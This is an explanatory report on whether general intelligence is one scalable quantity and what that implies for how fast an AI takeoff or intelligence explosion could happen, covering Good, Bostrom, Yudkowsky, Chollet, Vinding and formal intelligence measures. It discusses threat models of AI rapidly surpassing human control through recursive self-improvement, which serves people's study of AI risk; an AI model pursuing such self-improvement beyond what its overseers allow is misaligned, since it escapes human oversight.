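# Whether General Intelligence Is One Scalable Quantity, and What Human Use of Tools Implies for AI Takeoff

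## The claims in dispute and the terms they use

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People have argued since at least 1965 about how long a takeoff would last and whether one will happen at all. In that year the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines. Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later popularised the idea as the "singularity", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined it at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

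Many people who expect a short takeoff hold a single-scale view of intelligence. They think one could rank minds of all kinds, at least roughly, by how much of one general ability they have. On this view, a mouse has a little, a person has much more, and a machine could have more still. Critics make two separate replies. On the many-abilities view, intelligence is a set of abilities, and any way of reducing them to one number is arbitrary. On the tool-amplification view, people owe most of their power to tools, culture and institutions, AI is a further example of these, and together they were already improving themselves long before anyone built a computer.

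People who build AI also disagree about whether general intelligence exists. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as the news site The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Exchanges like this are hard for outsiders to judge, partly because people use the word "intelligence" in several senses.

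### Two senses of "intelligence"

Magnus Vinding, a writer critical of fast-takeoff arguments, distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence". The first is individual cognitive ability, which is what one mind can do by thinking, apart from the tools and institutions around it. This is close to the everyday meaning, and it is usually what people mean when they talk about IQ or *g*, the "general factor", a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests. The second is goal-achieving ability, which is the power of a person, a machine or a whole society to reach a wide range of goals, using every tool it has.

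Thinking helps people reach goals, so individual cognitive ability is part of goal-achieving ability. The dispute is over how large a part it is. Vinding gives the examples of constructing a large building and sending a spacecraft to the moon, which no mind can do by thought alone. Even the most brilliant engineer needs steel, cranes, surveying instruments, reliable suppliers, and many other people who know things the engineer does not.

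Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* gives a starker example, in reply to the remark that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. A competent head on a body without arms or legs would not escape from a lion, Vinding observes, and could only think about the tools it would have liked to have. This is a little unfair to the original remark, since lions have limbs too and limbs are not what sets humans apart from them. But it does illustrate that people who make such remarks often use "intelligence" to mean everything humans can do, when they have only argued for a claim about brains.

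The philosopher Toby Ord draws a related distinction between intelligence and capability in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, because it might have more raw potential than any human and still lack the practical experience, relationships and trust needed to run a large company. Ord estimates that the lag between superintelligence and competence in senior jobs could be from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. The range is so wide that it is more useful as an illustration of the distinction than as a forecast.

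Supporters and critics of the single-scale view can share the broader definition of intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals, and still disagree about whether it has a scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, takes as its guide a formal measure on which intelligence is average performance across all the tasks that a computer program could define, with simpler tasks counting for more. This is a version of goal-achieving ability, and the report treats it as a continuum. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), similarly defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. It concludes that nobody can add this capacity up into one number without arbitrary choices about which goals and environments matter most.

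### Takeoff and intelligence explosion

In this report, a fast takeoff is one that takes months or a few years. Some of the classic texts use a stricter standard. Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days, "moderate" if it took months or years, and "slow" if it took decades or centuries. Since then, "slow" has come to include shorter takeoffs. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a "slow" takeoff in which the world still goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years. Bostrom's moderate takeoff and Cotra's slow one both count as fast in this report, and a reader who sees "slow takeoff" in recent writing should check how the writer defines it.

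The start and end of a takeoff are also hard to define precisely. Writers usually measure it from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually every field. Bostrom sets a higher end point, an intellect vastly greater than all of humanity's combined.

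Some forecasters have looked for milestones that are easier to observe. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate 100%. Cotra prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in one calendar year once AI does all the scientists' intellectual work. Davidson's measure starts well before AI reaches human level, so the same takeoff can last several years by his measure and a few months by Bostrom's.

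An intelligence explosion is accelerating growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. A takeoff is a period of time, and an intelligence explosion is one possible reason for it to be short. In principle, a takeoff could be fast without an explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of the fast-takeoff view, wrote in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that self-improvement is only one factor in how quickly AI gains ability. His example was the board game Go, at which programs had recently improved very fast without redesigning themselves.

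Not every case of AI improving AI amounts to an explosion. The process is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies even to cases where humans still do almost all of the work or where the gains soon die out. In the older picture, a single program repeatedly rewrites its own source code until it far surpasses its makers. In the interview, Ord describes the process now under way as a gradual loop in which thousands of researchers and AI systems work together, with the AI systems taking on coding and simple experiments first. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions in which AI improves only software, software and chip technology, or both of these and chip production.

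"Accelerating" growth can still be slow. Under ordinary exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage every year. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that at 2% a year intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take about twenty years. Most people who write about an intelligence explosion therefore have in mind growth whose percentage rate itself rises as the machines get better.

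Ord notes that several recent mathematical models track growth in AI's efficiency, meaning how much research work a fixed stock of computers can do, instead of growth in its intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". An advantage of this approach is that efficiency has obvious units, unlike intelligence.

### The fast-takeoff argument in four premises

With these terms in hand, the argument that most of the dispute turns on is short.

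1. There is a general ability, which minds of all kinds have in greater or lesser amounts.
2. Machines can exceed the human level of that ability, and by a wide margin.
3. That ability is what improves AI.
4. The improvement feeds back quickly, so that each better system helps to produce the next within months or a few years, not decades.

If all four premises are true, a fast takeoff follows soon after machines pass the human level, unless something outside the argument intervenes, such as a war or a ban. The argument's best-known defenders are Good, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, Bostrom, the philosopher David Chalmers and Yudkowsky. A person can accept the first premise without accepting the others. Genewein and colleagues believe in a continuum of intelligence but say only that nobody can rule out continued acceleration, and they list many frictions that might prevent it.

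The argument also depends on some premises more than others. Few people now deny that machines can beat humans at many particular tasks, so the second premise is contentious mainly because of the words "human level" and "that ability". The third premise has to mean that enough extra ability would, on its own, keep AI improving. It is easy to overlook how strong this claim is, because it sounds like the truism that smarter researchers make faster progress.

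### Which premises the critics reject

Holders of the many-abilities view deny that there is one general ability. They include LeCun, the philosopher Susan Schneider, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who build on Schneider's work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel connect this view to takeoff by arguing that a graph of exploding intelligence plots intelligence against time, which requires a way to order intelligences from less to more.

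People hold this position for different reasons. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes a pluralism on which different forms of intelligence may be so alien to each other that no ranking makes sense. LeCun's objection is narrower. He thinks humans are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists, so "human-level" and "general" should never have become synonyms. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) proposes a different target, AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. That proposal implies a high estimate of what machines will be able to do.

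The tool-amplification view, held mainly by Vinding and the AI researcher François Chollet, mostly does not contest the first premise but challenges the next two. Vinding does not deny that a machine can outdo an unaided human brain, as pocket calculators have done at arithmetic for decades. The objection to the second premise is that an unaided brain is the wrong standard. To leave humanity behind, a machine would have to exceed what people can do with their laboratories, computers and trading partners, and that combined ability keeps growing.

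Genewein and colleagues call the human threshold a moving target because, in the extreme case, people could reach any level by first building a superintelligence and then using it. They therefore say that a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of expert-level people who work together on one problem for ten years using only the technology of 2010. This gives the term a definite but very demanding meaning. It also leaves Vinding's question open, because a system could meet this standard and still face people with much better tools than anyone had in 2010.

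The objection to the third premise is that thinking is only one of the things that improve AI. Chips, electricity, factories and money matter too, and each depends on further industries. Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, describes progress as movement along many axes, where better materials let people harvest more energy, which leads to better knowledge and better materials again. Vinding argues elsewhere that if AI improves this way, asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can.

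Neither group needs to attack the fourth premise directly, though doubts about the third tend to lead to doubts about the fourth, because feedback that has to pass through mines and chip factories is unlikely to be quick. Thorstad does attack the fourth premise directly, granting for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come near the human level, but disputing the growth rates. One can therefore thoroughly doubt a fast takeoff without taking either of the two positions above.

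### Two replies that do not stand or fall together

Chollet makes both replies. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary in which Chollet writes that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and, two points later, "We are our tools". The two claims are easy to mistake for a single claim because they so often appear together.

Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. A psychologist might regard *g* as real, believe that some people have much more of it than others, and still think that it explains little of the difference between a Stone Age camp and a space programme. This position combines the tool-amplification view with a single scale of intelligence. Someone else might deny that abilities add up to one number, yet think that the abilities behind scientific progress belong to individual minds. That person could expect AI to be far above human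 level at some tasks and below it at others, and still fear a fast takeoff if its strengths included AI research.

Neither reply is grounds for reassurance. Schneider warns that people who expect a recognisably human-like machine to come before superintelligence may be caught off guard by a system that never passes through that stage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that too narrow an idea of intelligence could lead people to miss the signs. Vinding has written that scepticism about an explosion is no reason to be unconcerned about AI, and that gradual growth across a whole economy brings serious risks of its own, such as a bad arrangement of power becoming permanent.

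Some of the danger does not depend on any of the four premises. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI's recent discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, that would let a user with limited access take control of a machine. The AI also drafted the repairs. An attacker with the same list could exploit the flaws without knowing where the system ranked on a general scale of intelligence, or how much its success depended on the tools that people had given it.

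## The case for a fast takeoff driven by general intelligence

The most quoted version of the fast-takeoff argument is a three-sentence passage in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good also wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so the passage is not really a warning.

### Good's argument, step by step

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
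2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. The machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

The fourth step is only implicit in Good's text, as Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but an explosion requires it. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

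The third step is stronger than it may look. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design, and it is a much better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their best work and so design a machine better than itself.

The fifth step is weaker, because a series of improvements can continue forever and still produce only a small total gain. If the first successor is 10% better than the original, the next 5% better than that, the next 2.5%, and so on, no machine in the series will ever be 22% better than the original. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the five steps include no rate of improvement and no reason why the gains should not shrink.

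Good's definition compares the machine with people at each activity separately, so the machine ranks higher however one weights the activities, and no single scale of intelligence is needed. His argument introduces a common scale when it says the machine could design "better" machines. The series can continue if each machine is better at designing machines, but the conclusion is about intelligence as a whole, so it depends on the assumption that whatever makes a machine a good designer also makes it good at most other things.

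### Bostrom's rate equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds a way of thinking about speed. Bostrom calls the effort that goes into making a system smarter "optimisation power", and the difficulty of making it smarter "recalcitrance". The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort and R is the difficulty. The left-hand side is the speed at which I is rising at a given moment.

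At first, all the effort comes from people. Bostrom expects this effort to increase once AI reaches about human level, because success will attract money and talent. The system's own work later becomes the main source of its improvement, at a point Bostrom calls the "crossover". From then on, O grows as I grows.

In the simplest case, O is proportional to I (O = cI) and the difficulty is a constant k. The equation becomes dI/dt = (c/k)I. Because I grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Benthall's (2017) critique of Bostrom, *Don't Fear the Reaper*, shows that growth is still exponential if a team of people adds a constant amount of effort from outside.

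Now suppose R falls as I rises, so that a system twice as intelligent finds the next gain half as hard. Then R = k/I, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c/k)I². This is faster than exponential growth, since each doubling takes half as long as the one before. On paper, I becomes infinite after a finite time. Ord knows of no one in the field who literally expects this. One of Bostrom's example curves goes to infinity after 18 months, but Bostrom adds that its assumptions would fail as the system neared the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

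Benthall adds a slower case, in which difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence. Effort and difficulty then cancel out, so intelligence grows linearly. The table compares the three cases, assuming that the system supplies all the effort and that the first doubling takes one year.

| Difficulty (R) as intelligence (I) rises | Growth of I | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | Faster than exponential | Just under 2 years |
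| Stays constant | Exponential | About 10 years |
| Rises in proportion | Linear | About 1,000 years |

Effort grows with intelligence in the same way in all three rows, so self-improvement alone does not determine whether a takeoff is fast. A defender of fast takeoff also needs a reason to think the difficulty will not rise much.

Bostrom describes several ways a fast takeoff could happen. A project might have everything it needs except one key insight. It might buy many times more hardware. Or a system that has just learned to read well might read the whole internet and quickly become far more capable. This last scenario now looks less plausible, because developers train language models on much of the internet long before the models reach human level. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to this part of the book, anticipated the problem by asking why a human-level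 system would not already have read most of the internet.

Growth in effort is therefore the stronger half of Bostrom's case. It depends on reaching the crossover, which may be harder than it sounds, according to the guide. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. Many products help their makers a little in this way without setting off an explosion. To set one off, AI would have to do a large share of the work of making AI.

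### Where the equation assumes a single number

Bostrom's equation adopts the single-scale view by treating intelligence as one quantity, I. To calculate its rate of change, intelligence must be a number, and ranking systems from less to more intelligent is not enough. Ord illustrates this with chess. Computers' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen in roughly a straight line. But Elo is the logarithm of another measure, based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, it is hard to say what "exponential growth in intelligence" means, and Benthall notes that Bostrom gives no units for any of the equation's three quantities.

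*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI's reply to a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, defends Bostrom on this point. Bostrom calls the single dimension a simplification and says that the equations are "intended for illustration only". He also makes fun of the idea of a superintelligence with an IQ of 6,455, since nobody would know from the number what the machine could do, and it might only be extremely good at IQ tests.

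This defence seems fair, but if the equation is only an illustration, it cannot be evidence that a fast takeoff is likely, though it can show how feedback might produce one. Chalmers's version of the argument starts from programming ability, so it doesn't need the variable I.

### Why Yudkowsky expects large gains

Bostrom's equation also leaves open how far above human level a machine could get before the gains ran out. Yudkowsky thinks it could get very far, partly because he thinks people misjudge the range of possible minds. He argues that a village idiot and Einstein would be almost at the same point on a scale that also included mice, chimpanzees and every machine that someone could build, because both have human brains built to nearly the same plan. The distance between them seems enormous only in everyday life. If so, a machine at the village idiot's level would need only a little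 more progress to pass Einstein, and there is no reason for progress to stop there. MIRI adds that if one generation of random genetic shuffling can produce an Einstein, deliberate engineering ought to be able to do much more.

Machines also have advantages that no brain has. A skull does not limit their size, and their owners can copy them, edit them and let them share memories. Bostrom estimates that it is physically possible for machines to think at least a million times faster than brains, since transistors already switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. MIRI calculates that at that speed, a group of AI scientists with no other advantage over human scientists could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day.

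The speed and copying arguments do not depend on a scale of intelligence, since speed and the number of copies have obvious units. Davis objected to them on other grounds, arguing that an elephant's bigger brain does not make it superintelligent compared with a mouse, and that being quick does not let squirrels dominate turtles. MIRI answers that these gaps are tiny compared with a millionfold one, and that evolution could probably not have produced the machine advantages, so their absence from nature is weak evidence against them. But MIRI concedes that if a discovery requires a huge particle accelerator, the time and materials needed to build it may matter more than how fast anyone thinks.

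The comparison with chimpanzees is probably the most intuitive part of the case. Yudkowsky describes a chimpanzee as a smaller brain "running the previous generation of software". The difference between the two brains looks modest, yet only humans have walked on the Moon. Natural selection never favored rocket-building, so that ability must have come from a broader improvement in how humans learn and solve problems. If a modest change to a brain once added that much ability to achieve goals, a similar change above the human level might add as much again, and humans would be no better able to foresee the results than chimpanzees were to foresee rockets. This inference works only if brains, rather than accumulated culture, account for most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Proponents of the tool-amplification view deny that they do.

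Another of Yudkowsky's examples fits this inference poorly. A person in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects temperature. Yudkowsky uses this to show how baffling a more capable mind's plans might look. But people in 1517 had the same brains as people today. They lacked five centuries of accumulated knowledge and tools, so the example arguably fits Vinding's position better than Yudkowsky's.

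### An ordering without a number

All this assumes that one mind can meaningfully be called "more general" than a very different one. Yudkowsky defends that assumption in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. Chollet had cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world has regularities that a random draw from all possible problems would lack, and that some methods can learn many more of these regularities than others.

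Yudkowsky gives the example of several ways to predict a coin that may not be fair. The crudest always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule estimates the bias from past tosses, putting the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After a couple of hundred tosses, it does about as well as the crude rule on the 73% coin, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person can also notice when the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction above the person, because this ideal method, which no real computer could run, can learn any pattern that a short program could generate.

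The coin example is the best argument for the single-scale view in the fast-takeoff literature, and it does not involve IQ or *g*. Each method in the example can do nearly everything the previous one can, and more, so the methods can be ranked without deciding how much each task counts. The argument therefore only ranks minds whose abilities contain one another in this way. If a machine is better than people at mathematics but worse at running a business, the example does not show whether the machine or people are more general.

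Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, still argue from general ability. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that "general intelligence" is a meaningful concept. Humans fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales in vehicles they designed, although their ancestors did neither. Generality also comes in degrees. The chess computer Deep Blue could not even play draughts, while the methods behind the Go program AlphaGo also worked for chess and Atari games.

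Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging a system's generality by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows. They compare a driver who has memorised a few routes with one who has studied the map and can find a way to anywhere in town. Their argument relies on generality being a single ability that a system can have more or less of, but they admit that no mature formal theory of it exists and that they cannot say how to measure it.

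### Cases that rely on automated research

Other recent defenders of a fast takeoff argue from the growth of research effort. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) measure "AI research effort" by how many human researchers, working remotely, it would take to make the same contribution. They estimate that AI developers were cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run AI grew about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year, compared with growth of less than 5% a year in human research effort.

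If AI research effort grew to equal that of all human researchers, then at these rates the combined effort would be 13 times as large a year later. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

This conclusion does not depend on an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that AI's improvements to its own software would produce accelerating progress. In their scenario without such a feedback loop, AI research effort still grows more than tenfold a year on average for a decade, mostly because companies keep buying and building more computers. Their case can therefore hold even if the fourth premise of the previous section's argument is false, at least while the investment continues.

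It is less independent of the first premise, because counting researchers assumes that AI can do the whole job of a researcher, or something equally useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think their figure of 25 is too low, because developers could use the gains to make AI researchers smarter instead of more numerous. They mention a 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat a team of tens of thousands who discussed and voted on each move. If one exceptional mind can be worth more than a crowd, the quality of AI researchers matters as well as their number, but MacAskill and Moorhouse do not try to quantify its effect.

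The newest major statement of the case, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), narrows the claim further. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the workforce that does AI research, and that workforce produces better AI systems. They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved system almost at once, whereas new chips and factories usually take years.

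Recent arguments for a fast takeoff use evidence that was not available to Good and Bostrom. Anthropic has reported that the share of its research and development work done by AI without close human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a tenfold error in either direction, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. The estimate divides that by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models used in one set of AI research tasks, on runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. It assumes that expert-quality AI will cost no more to run than today's models, which is far from certain.

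This loop does not require AI to be good at everything. Chan and colleagues say the resulting systems might be superhuman in some fields of research but not at other tasks, such as handling physical objects. They accept that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, and they list obstacles that could prevent one, including diminishing returns and a shortage of computing power for experiments. But showing that intelligence has no single scale would not be enough to refute their argument.

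They do return to a single number when they try to calculate how fast the loop would run. In place of Bostrom's I, their model has a quantity A, for "software quality", which is meant to cover both making AI cheaper to run and making it able to do new things. They call it frustrating that nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. If A measures only running costs, doubling it doubles the number of researchers. If it measures new abilities, they have to assume that these can also be converted into a number of extra researchers, which they call potentially questionable.

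## The case that intelligence has no single scale

Chan and colleagues have difficulty with "software quality" because nobody knows how to weigh new abilities against lower running costs. Putting all minds on one scale raises a much broader version of this problem, since it requires deciding how much each ability counts relative to the others. People who hold the many-abilities view think there is no right way to decide this, and some doubt that very different minds can be compared at all.

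### Realists and pluralists

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Ninell Oldenburg, Ruchira Dhar and Anders Søgaard describe two opposed views of intelligence that AI researchers often hold without saying so. Realists believe that one universal process makes things intelligent, whether they are dolphins, people or machines. They also believe that science can discover this process and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists think there are many such processes, that each makes sense only in the setting where it developed, and that comparisons between very different systems are impossible or meaningless.

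Realists and pluralists can disagree about the same evidence. When larger language models improve steadily at many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at their own benchmarks. Many researchers hold views in between. Someone might believe in a universal process, for example, but test abilities one by one because no universal test is practical yet.

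Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the dispute with desert ants, which find their way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. In a forest full of obstacles, this method would be far worse than steering by landmarks. Pluralists conclude that no way of navigating is best overall. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, with different equipment. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description human observers impose, and that ants and people have different problems because they are different creatures in different surroundings.

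On that last answer, every creature has its own problem, so any strategy that keeps a species alive counts as intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues admit that the word then loses its "discriminatory power". They suggest asking about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others, or how efficient or inventive it is compared with them. This seems sensible, since danger is what many people in the takeoff debate care about anyway, but it brings back comparisons between systems. Someone who thinks that people are more versatile than ants needs a milder version of the many-abilities view.

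### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument

Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer a milder version. They accept that intelligence comes in degrees, and that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. They reject the single-scale view, which they call the linear model. Their argument can be put in six steps:

1. "Human-level intelligence", the usual landmark on the line, keeps shifting. Chess mastery was a pinnacle of intellect until machines achieved it.
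2. The landmark is vague, because nobody knows how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses.
3. It is arguably unprincipled too. Apes presumably have general intelligence, and nobody uses them as the standard.
4. A single capacity underlying all intelligent behaviour might solve these problems, but it is doubtful that one exists.
5. Without one, intelligence is the capacity to achieve many different goals in many different environments, and no way of sorting and weighting these is privileged.
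6. So any single score for intelligence is arbitrary.

The first three steps concern only the use of "human level" as a landmark. A single scale of intelligence could exist even if that landmark were poorly chosen, just as a thermometer with a badly chosen zero still measures temperature. The argument therefore depends mostly on steps 4 and 5.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel support step 4 with the example of vision. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as AI researchers discovered when they tried to program it. Vision is not obviously part of the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles, but a measure of intelligence that left it out would ignore a large part of what human minds do. Some psychologists think human test scores reveal one general ability, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that a correlation found in one species need not hold in others. Language models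 already score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this plainly does not establish human-level general intelligence.

For step 5, Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a careful attempt to build a scale. Someone lists every type of task, weights each one, measures how well a system does, and combines the results, perhaps with a penalty for being very bad at anything important. This "Model X" gives the system an intelligence score of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

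They do not build either model, so they assert this claim more than they demonstrate it. The claim would be false if one set of weights were clearly better than all the others.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to find weights that do not depend on any culture or species. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and the measure that guides Genewein and colleagues' report is of this kind. The formula is:

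Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that responds to the agent's actions with new observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
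- V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that the weighted rewards are added together, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's "universal intelligence".

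An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another therefore counts for 1/1,024 as much.

The formula needs unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. They want agents that make this sort of judgement to score higher on their measure.

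Some of the resulting rankings are reasonable. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward ranks higher.

The choice of weights is the disputed step, because changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One reason to doubt that appeal is that the razor is a rule about what to believe, and it does not obviously follow that success in simple worlds matters more than success in complicated ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

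The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the machine could reverse the ranking of two agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that without such a restriction the effect can be as large as possible. AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run, has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Leike and Hutter constructed weights that strongly favour an environment in which an agent that ever departs from one particular way of behaving gets no further reward. Weights like these can bring almost any agent, however foolish, arbitrarily close to the top score, and can bring AIXI, which was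 designed for the original weights, arbitrarily close to the bottom. Although Hutter co-invented the measure, he and Leike conclude that it is "entirely subjective".

A defender could fairly say that nobody would choose such a contrived reference machine, but that defense requires saying which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe this as a long-standing open question with no answer in sight. Until it has an answer, Legg and Hutter's formula is a very precise Model X, and other reference machines provide the Model Ys.

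### When the weights matter

How much this weakens the idea of a single scale depends on which systems one compares. Suppose three tasks are each scored from 0 to 100. A human scores 60 on all of them, machine A scores very high on two and low on the third, and machine B scores higher than the human on all three.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
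|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine A | 95 | 90 | 30 | 71.7 | 55 |
| Machine B | 95 | 90 | 70 | 85 | 79 |

Machine A beats the human by 71.7 to 60 with equal weights but loses by 55 to 60 with the other weights. If the first two tasks count equally, the human scores higher than A once the third task has more than 52% of the weight. The scores alone therefore don't determine whether A is above or below human level.

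Equal weights aren't neutral, because the average they give depends on how the tasks are divided up. Suppose the third task is running a business, and another tester splits it into hiring, planning and negotiating, with A scoring 30 on each. There are now five tasks, and A's average with equal weights is 55, though the machine hasn't changed. Weighting the original three tasks 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 gives the same result.

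Researchers who measure AI face the same choice. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, assesses whether an AI matches a well-educated adult across a range of cognitive abilities, using tests designed for people, and adds up the results. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) calls equal weights arbitrary and proposes giving more weight to the abilities most central to human intelligence. This weighting has a clear rationale, but it uses the human mind as the standard, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to.

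A single score also depends on how far strengths are allowed to make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a system with no long-term memory is not general, however high its average. It uses a family of averages in which one setting, *p*, controls how heavily weak results count. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and machine A scores 71.7. When *p* is −1, A scores 54.6 and falls behind the human, even though the three tasks still have equal weights. As *p* falls further, A's score approaches 30, its worst result.

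All these methods assume that a point on one test is worth the same as a point on another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) notes that a rise of 0.05 on a legal test need not be the same amount of improvement as a rise of 0.05 on a quantitative test, even if both are scored from 0 to 1.

Machine B beats the human on every task, so it stays ahead with any weights, for any value of *p*, and even if points on one test are worth more than points on another. The many-abilities objection is therefore strong against claims about systems with uneven abilities, but it has no force against a system that is better at everything, as Good's ultraintelligent machine is by definition.

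Being better at everything means being better at every task on some list. If a fourth task were added at which the human beat B, the weights would matter again. Leike and Hutter prove an extreme version of this: if the list includes every environment a program could describe, no agent is better than another in all of them, because some environment always favours the other agent. In practice, people care about much shorter lists. A machine that beat human researchers at every part of AI research would, like B, rank above them on that list under any weighting, even if it could not pick up a cup.

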